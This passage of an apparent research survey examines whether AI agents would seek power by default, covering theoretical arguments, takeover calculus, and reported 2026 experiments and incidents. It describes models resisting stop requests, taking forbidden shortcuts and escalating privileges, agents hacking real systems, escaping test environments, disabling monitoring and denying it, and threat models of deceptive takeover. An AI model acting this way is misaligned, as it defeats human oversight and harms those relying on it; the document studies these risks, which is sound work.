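She would also lean towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and will certainly choose *a* if she changes her desires now. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she prefers. She might also care about whether her desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.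 Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires even this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

Finally, Sia would lean towards choices that allow more choices later, for the same reason that most agents in the shutdown example carry on. Gallow shows that this tendency has little to do with survival. Suppose Sia can either stop, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible sequences of choices than stopping does, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

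None of this makes Sia likely to destroy humanity. She might face fewer choices in a future without people, since other agents create decisions for her to make. And even if she is more likely to do one thing than another, she may still be unlikely to do it. If you ask Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

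### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts anyone has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In a 2026 paper, he makes three objections to Turner and colleagues.

Thorstad first objects that these results only prove resistance to shutdown, which helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. One could reply that people control the off switch, so an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to take control away from them. Thorstad accepts that this reply would work if agents saw totally disempowering people as the only way to stay on. But an agent might instead hide a copy of itself, or make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

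He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states where the agent could settle, and the outside world still has three, then by the counting argument 10 out of 13 agents will go to Dreamland for good. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

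The Dreamland objection weakens the theorems more than the idea behind them. An agent that wants to cure a disease has a use for laboratories but not for Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't play chess while it is off, and this argument doesn't depend on counting states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent can behave badly under most reassignments of its values without being likely to behave badly. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives to these two outcomes were swapped, he would be a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most of the possible reassignments criminal without making him any more dangerous. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the similar point that most arrangements of car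 parts do not make a working car, yet most cars work because somebody put the parts together on purpose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, concludes that theorems that assume nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

This is a good reason not to treat the three quarters as a forecast, but it is weaker as reassurance, because Thorstad's upbringing gave him decent values and the dispute is about whether training will do the same for AI. He considers several ways training might fail, including that developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or that a system may learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. For example, one system that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but says that no known case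 comes close to the kind of agent the argument requires, one that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values something else enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad also thinks that more capable systems will make fewer crude mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a powerful agent would do, because an agent could recite moral reasons without caring about them. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in his 2024 paper.

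### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea without Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards. The agents in his model can have any preferences over a finite set of outcomes, and they choose whatever gives them the best result on average. He treats their goals as unknown and assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

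Tarsney defines power as the ability to affect how likely different outcomes are. Position X gives an agent more power than position Y if the agent could do everything in X that it could do in Y, and more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose X. If X makes an agent better at whatever it attempts, as extra money or energy roughly does, practically every agent will choose X and will accept at least a small risk of something worse to get it. Survival fits the definition of greater power fairly well, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

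Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them correctly for agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

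This problem matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power does not have to trade one ability for another. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most of them would be tempted to seek it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to make very large sacrifices to get it. In a world more like today's, where many agents compete and none has a realistic prospect of total control, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

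In Tarsney's sense of power, an agent can have power without taking it from another. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, which gives each of them complete control over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that wants power would also want to disempower others. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, so for all he has shown, these systems might reliably dislike power or use it well.

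### Replacing random goals with likely ones

Katzke proposes asking whether power would be useful for the goals that training is likely to produce, since developers do not pick goals at random. He expects these goals to resemble human ones, because developers will try to build systems that want what people want, and the systems will learn from text and other data that people have produced. Money and status help with many human goals. Most of Gallow's counterexamples have little force here, because hardly anyone's main goal is something like pressing two buttons in turn.

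This mainly strengthens the claim about usefulness. An agent with human-like goals would have a use for power, but it would probably also share some of people's reasons for not pursuing power at any cost. People care about one another and get tired of politics, and many would prefer a quiet life to running the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to wipe out every rival, because it may care at least a little about people in other states. They are sympathetic to the suggestion that AI systems, too, might want power but not enough to seek human extinction.

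A defender of Katzke can answer that people behave well partly because they are weak. No individual can take over the world alone, and trying usually ends badly for those who do. Thorstad argues that weakness is not the whole explanation, because most people find world domination unappealing. He is probably right about most people, but the case that matters most is an agent that could take total power at almost no risk. Nobody has ever seen a person turn down that opportunity, so our experience of ordinary people is weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

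Training might also pass on human ambitions more reliably than human restraint, because it rewards agents for completing difficult tasks, which they can do well without caring much about anyone they affect. But developers can also penalise an agent for deceiving or harming people while it works. Katzke's repair therefore replaces a mathematical question with one about what training produces, which he says needs an empirical answer.

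### Clean and messy agents

So far the argument has treated an AI system as a goal plus an excellent method of pursuing it. Carlsmith calls this "clean" agency. In a "messy" agent, goals, habits, impulses and skills are tangled together, and it may be impossible to tell them apart. People are fairly messy. When someone wants to be healthy and also wants a second dessert, the two desires compete, and the person isn't working out which choice better serves a single overall aim.

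Katzke uses the distinction to separate intelligence from the kind of rationality that the argument needs. A messy system might run a company better than any human, using habits that training had refined over millions of business decisions. It might never consider seizing control of the country, because nothing in its training made that an option. If such a system is superintelligent, superintelligence does not guarantee that an agent will notice and take every useful means.

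A messy agent that could reflect on its own thinking might try to become more rational, because more rational agents are generally better at getting what they want. Becoming more rational would make it better at seeing the benefits of further improvement, and so on. Katzke calls the level at which this process starts to sustain itself the "point of critical rationality". If an agent has to be more rational than this before it starts to seek power, developers could test a system that had just passed the critical point and correctly find it harmless, and it would then become dangerous without any further help from them.

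Katzke adds that the agent would need an effective way to change itself and the freedom to use it. Developers might be able to deny it both. The agent might also stop before it had removed every inconsistency. Bostrom observes that a clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a series of bets that it is certain to lose overall. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, has little reason to spend effort on removing every inconsistency.

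Even if the agent did become fully consistent, it would not have to become ruthless. Suppose a messy agent wants to succeed at its work but also dislikes controlling people. Becoming more rational will make it resolve this conflict, but rationality alone does not determine which desire prevails. The agent may turn its vague reluctance to control people into a firm principle. Katzke's critical point therefore explains how an agent might come to pursue its goals more single-mindedly, but not which goals it would keep.

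### When seizing power would pay

Carlsmith has since looked more closely at when it would make sense for an AI system to try to take over the world, the most extreme kind of power-seeking. The system must be able to plan a takeover, consider such a plan, and keep to it long enough to carry it out. Its planning must actually drive its behaviour. Its goals must also concern results in the world, far enough in the future for a takeover to help achieve them. A takeover would not help a system whose only goal is to bring you coffee within five minutes if taking over the world would take longer than that.

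Many of these conditions describe what customers want from an AI agent, but Carlsmith regards the time horizon as a weaker point. An agent meant to make money over the next year has to care about at least that year, but this does not show that it would care about the next thousand years.

An agent that meets all the conditions still has to prefer its best plan for taking over to its best alternative. Carlsmith divides this choice into five factors: how satisfied the agent would be without a takeover, how much it would value the world after a successful one, how much it would dislike the things it had to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. They fit into a simple inequality. Let *B* be the value to the agent of its best alternative, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *W* the value of a successful one, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting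 there. If *W* is greater than *F*, an attempt with probability *p* of success is worth making when

*p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*)

Some invented numbers show how much the answer can vary:

| Agent | *B* | *W* | *F* | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets almost nothing it wants without power | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Does fairly well without power | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
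| Wants one paperclip and is 99.9% sure it has one | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Does fairly well without power and strongly dislikes harming people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

Bostrom's paperclip-checker resembles the agent in the third row. It would take over the world to be a little more certain about its paperclips, but only if the attempt carried almost no risk. Carlsmith notes that even a 1 per cent chance of losing the paperclip would make the plan look much less attractive.

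Carlsmith therefore thinks the classic argument relies heavily on assuming that an AI system could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is certain, the agent doesn't have to worry about failure, so the test becomes whether *W* is greater than *B*. Having many routes also makes the agent's inhibitions less likely to stop it. An agent that had learned not to lie, for example, might find a plan that deceived people without quite meeting its own definition of lying. A less capable system has fewer routes, so its designers have a better chance of giving it inhibitions that cover all of them.

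Even an extremely capable agent might not attempt a takeover. It may not want one that requires wrecking the world's factories and power stations, or one that leaves it sharing control with AI systems that have different goals. It may also have a good lawful alternative, such as selling its work and buying what it wants. Agents that did this could still end up owning most of the world, which might permanently weaken human control even if none of them attempted a takeover.

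### How strong a default?

The theory gives good support to the claim that power would be useful to most agents with long-term goals in the outside world. It gives much less support to the claim that these agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. Whether they would do so also depends on their chances of success and how much they care about anything that would hold them back.

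Katzke assumes that the system is superintelligent and would succeed if it tried to gain power, which largely settles how likely it would be to succeed. Given that assumption, Tarsney's and Carlsmith's conclusions favour the second step of the case against building, that agentic transformative AI would seek power over people. One should expect such a system to be at least strongly tempted to do so if developers had no control over what it cared about, but they have some, and none of these arguments establishes how much. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and companies already have commercial reasons to counteract a drive towards power. The second step holds only if their ordinary efforts to do so would fail.

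If a transformative AI could not easily overpower humanity, the theory does not show that it would more likely than not seek power on this scale. It could fail if it tried, and its designers could notice and switch it off. It might therefore do better by cooperating, even if its designers would not have chosen its goals. But Bostrom warns that an agent that behaves well only because it benefits from doing so would turn on people as soon as it stopped benefiting.

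The case against building can still rest on the size of the risk. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and a much lower chance would worry most people. But this argument needs an estimate of how likely power-seeking is, which no theorem about random goals can provide.

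## What experiments and incidents show about power-seeking

Companies now train and deploy agents, and publish some of what goes wrong. Their experience is direct evidence about whether ordinary commercial training is enough to stop agents from seeking power.

Evidence that AI seeks power by default would have to show models doing so unprompted. The behavior would have to appear in different models doing different jobs, not just in one model in a contrived scenario, because instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. It would also have to persist after the safety training that companies already do. The evidence would be stronger if power-seeking increased as models became more capable.

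Researchers also have to decide which acts to count as power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes the usual proxies, such as escaping human control or winning by illegitimate means. In one example it recounts, agents playing chess against a very strong program sometimes altered the position on the board, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. Altering the board is cheating, but it is very different from seeking power over people.

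### Shortcuts when the approved route fails

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on seven computing tasks of the kind an office might give an agent. Each task has an approved route and a shortcut that would normally break the rules. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can scale back services, request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 trials.

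The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1 per cent. In about a fifth of those, the rules allowed it. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

The differences between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. When the approved route worked and the shortcut was forbidden, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked the approved route, that number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it in 17 of 210 trials if it helped with the task, but in only 1 of 210 if it did not. An agent that valued resources for their own sake should have taken some even when they didn't help. These agents took resources when they were useful, as Bostrom's argument predicts,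 though on a very small scale.

Most of the agents that broke the rules had first tried to follow them. The model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and had no permitted way to get them, so it took them from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut the rate of rule-breaking on blocked tasks from 13 in 18 to 4 in 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

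*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models, each running a Linux computer through ten tasks in a row, with enough access to grant itself extra privileges or set up a way to regain access later. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see the names of later tasks and mistakenly started on them before anyone had assigned them.

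In some runs, the researchers warned the agents that they would be terminated if they failed too many tasks. Omohundro's argument suggests that this should increase power-seeking, but the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 without it. These numbers are too small to show much in either direction. But when Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below the threshold, it went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination. This is a form of self-preservation, but of a kind most employers would welcome in a worker, since it consisted of working harder at the assigned tasks.

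### Stopping when told to

The agents' most striking behaviour was resistance to a change of goal, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately from those scores. Partway through a run, the researchers sent the agent a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The models generally objected that the message might not be genuine. Operators want agents to be suspicious of strangers' instructions, so it is hard to know whether these refusals were caution or an excuse to carry on.

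In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity by giving agents a way to check whether a request to stop came from their operator. They inserted stop requests at ten points in each of 150 records of agents at work, using six wordings at each point, and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

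Before adding the check, the researchers had run a smaller version of the experiment without it. On the command-line tasks, the models failed to comply at these rates:

| Model | With a way to check the request | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
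| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown therefore disappears once the agent can find out who is asking, but some remains. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Agents often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3, told to stop because its budget was almost gone, wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget". The models complied most often when the message said the task had been cancelled. A cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, so this fits a tendency to finish the job better than a tendency to stay switched on.

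These results meet some of the conditions for a default, since the behaviour appears without encouragement and most models show some of it. But it is rare, and some of the most capable models almost always stopped. That doesn't show that capability makes agents safer, because the companies with the strongest models may also put more work into safety training. It does suggest that ordinary training can greatly reduce this kind of behaviour.

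*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, but denies that this shows they would resist when doing so would lead to existential catastrophe. In an earlier experiment, models solving maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. An instruction to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. The Grok 4 result is a reason for caution about relying on instructions, though the experiment involved only a few maths problems.

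### Do more capable models fail more consistently?

Disempowering humanity would require an agent to take a great many steps towards one end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by making scattered mistakes that serve no goal. They usually put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

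Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea to the probabilities that models gave each answer.

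The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at pursuing it consistently.

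Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their results lend some support to the view that AI systems are "messy" agents, but less than that conclusion suggests. They think the training goals for their tasks were not badly specified, and they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could account for most of the error as models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance. Developers have good reason to use such methods because customers want reliable agents, but the added reliability may extend to behavior the customers don't want. The models they tested date from 2025, and some agents can now complete a week's programming, which requires them to stay on task for a long time.

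### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents caused harm outside the laboratory. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

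Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published harmful software in a public repository, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. It also looked for money to pay for things it needed. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, and Anthropic at first took this at face value. When researchers later re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the episode to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue working.

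Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most re-runs, so its restraint may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

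In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the agents to hide their actions. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity, so the scan does not show how rare such behaviour is when the opportunity exists. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

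OpenAI's agents worked together. They broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes agents that escaped restricted test environments and got into OpenAI's systems. Some did so to cheat on tests and others to gain "greater freedom of movement", in the words of Shepparton News. Agents also used public websites to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called one such episode, on a wiki, an instance of misalignment. A follow-up by Fortune (2026) reported that agents on other sites traded more than 100 messages while trying to answer a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

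Two later disclosures are harder to interpret. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) includes one case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase does not establish a motive, though it sounds like a wish for independence. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one then denied it.

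### A wish for power, or reckless persistence?

An agent that wanted power for its own sake would gather it even when the task didn't require it and would try to keep it afterwards, whereas a recklessly persistent agent takes what the task seems to require and then has no further use for it. Anthropic's four incidents and the messages about cancer statistics fit reckless persistence. The agents that wanted more freedom of movement could fit either description, since an agent in a restricted environment may need more freedom to finish its work. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on very hard or impossible tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly produced their largest effect by blocking the approved route.

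The distinction hardly matters for the theory of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money and used other people's login details to help it find a secret, just as Omohundro's chess robot would acquire money to play better chess. Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking also covers hacking that only serves a task, so at least some of the 2026 incidents were power-seeking by that definition.

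The distinction matters more for predicting catastrophe. Retrieving a secret from a computer doesn't require disempowering humanity, and an agent that cares only about that task has no reason to keep what it has taken. The danger grows as people give agents longer and more open-ended work. An agent responsible for keeping a company profitable for twenty years would have a lasting use for money and influence, and a reason to prevent anyone from replacing it. If it were as reckless as Mythos 5, it could become very dangerous without wanting power for its own sake.

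Reckless persistence may also be easier to correct, because it leaves obvious traces and often makes an agent worse at its job. An agent seeking long-term power, by contrast, would have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement. This is evidence that ordinary safety work can reduce such behaviour even if it arises by default, but 30 per cent is still a high rate, and Anthropic never found a single root cause.

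### What artificial tests cannot show

The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would have done if they had thought it was real. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in 11 of their 1,680 transcripts that a model suspected a test, but they could not count models that suspected one without writing it down. Some older experiments cast the model as a character in a fictional situation, so its bad behaviour might just have been role-play.

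Tests are also short. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task, but suggest that power-seeking might take days or weeks to develop. And tests cover only the situations their designers think of. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated, so its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

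METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids one of these problems by leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of these incidents happened during real use. But companies choose what to publish and often give little detail, so the catalogue cannot show how common such incidents are.

Tarsney and Carlsmith would expect an AI agent to be most tempted to seek power when it had a real chance to take over the world, and no safe experiment can offer that chance. A test can offer some cloud credits or a way to avoid shutdown. A harmless agent would leave the credits alone, but so might an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity. Low rates of misbehaviour in today's models are therefore reassuring about those models, but they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligent model would behave well.

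### METR's judgement of the current risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto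 or redact the review but redacted nothing.

Katzke's argument is about a system without those limits, so METR's main reason for thinking current models are safe would not apply to it. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

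## Does "do not build it" follow?

Suppose Katzke is right that transformative AI would be agentic and power-seeking by default. For his conclusion to follow, catastrophe must also be likely enough to outweigh what people would gain from transformative AI, and not building it must be better than the other ways of avoiding catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

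| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | AI may not progress that far by 2070 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | Specialised systems may do the work without agents |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| 4. Power-seeking | 65% | People may respond to earlier warnings |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | People may contain the damage |
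| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems in charge may create a good future |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Accepting both of Katzke's claims more or less means granting premises 1 to 4. If those four are certain, the chance rises to 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent. If only premises 1 and 2, which concern agency, are certain, it is about 10 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the claim about power-seeking, which is also harder to establish.

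Even at 38 per cent, humanity probably keeps control. Carlsmith points out that the threshold in premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage, is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, and that losing all power over the future is far worse. After a frightening failure, people might recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of AI system. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

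In some of the futures where humanity keeps control, it therefore bans the dangerous systems, and it would be odd to cite those futures as a reason not to ban them. Katzke's "by default" also leaves out special precautions. Without them the risk would be higher than 38 per cent, but Carlsmith does not estimate how much higher.

Catastrophe is more likely than not only if the probability of premise 5 is above about 53 per cent. Katzke assumes that the system would succeed, which makes premise 5 certain and the risk 95 per cent. Two possibilities that Carlsmith takes seriously could be used to argue for this assumption. AI might improve so quickly that people have no time to learn from early failures, or misaligned systems might behave well until nobody can stop them. Whether it is assumed or argued for, the claim that people would fail to contain a power-seeking AI is a further premise that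 does not follow from the two defaults.

Carlsmith calls his numbers "highly-unstable". He warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts more generally that "linear" models of this kind can capture AI risk, and distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, as with dice, from uncertainty, where nobody knows them.

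By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He added that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only serious excuse for trying is that somebody else might build it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

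### Building now or never

Whether a risk of 10 or 38 per cent is worth taking depends on what people would get in return. Let today's world, including whatever future it would have without transformative AI, be worth 1. Let success be worth 1 + *b* and catastrophe 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) on average, which is better than never building only if

*p* < *b*/(1 + *b*)

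If success would make the world twice as good, *b* is 1 and building is the better choice at any risk below 50 per cent. If success would make the world ten times as good, *b* is 9 and the limit rises to 90 per cent. A 38 per cent risk is acceptable in both cases. At that risk, never building would be better only if success improved the world by less than about 61 per cent. At Katzke's 95 per cent, success would have to make the world more than 20 times as good to justify building.

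Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today could gain even more than that. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Building therefore increases their average remaining life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. In the formula above, *b* is 34. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, and a 38 per cent risk would be too high.

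Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

One weakness of this reasoning is that hardly anyone values 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom himself notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Extra money also matters less as people get richer. The economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones found in 2024 that the planner's choice depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption declines.

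If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, enough growth can justify almost any risk. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all future growth together adds at most twice as much as the first doubling, and *b* can never exceed that. Longer lives are different because they give people more years to enjoy what they have. Jones found that the planner would accept much more risk if AI also reduced deaths.

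The size of *b* also depends on what would happen without transformative AI. AI adds less if ordinary research would eventually cure most diseases anyway, and more if engineered pandemics or nuclear war would probably destroy civilisation first. The economic work can also support moving faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Bostrom also summarises, argued in 2020 that faster growth might shorten the dangerous period humanity is in, when it can build weapons that could end civilisation but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

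The formula also treats humanity as a single gambler, but a few companies would take the risk on behalf of eight billion people. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to do that. The people bearing the risk also have different interests. Bostrom accepts that someone who is old, ill or poor has more reason to want superintelligence soon than someone who is young and comfortable.

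### Building later

So far the only alternative considered to building now has been never building, which most supporters of a halt do not want. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Carlsmith thinks humanity will need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

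Waiting helps if the risk falls in the meantime, but people go on dying while they wait. Bostrom's basic model balances the two. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the death rate after success. The delay that gives people now alive the longest lives on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

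If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With the 38 per cent left over from Carlsmith's estimates as the starting risk, the formula gives these results:

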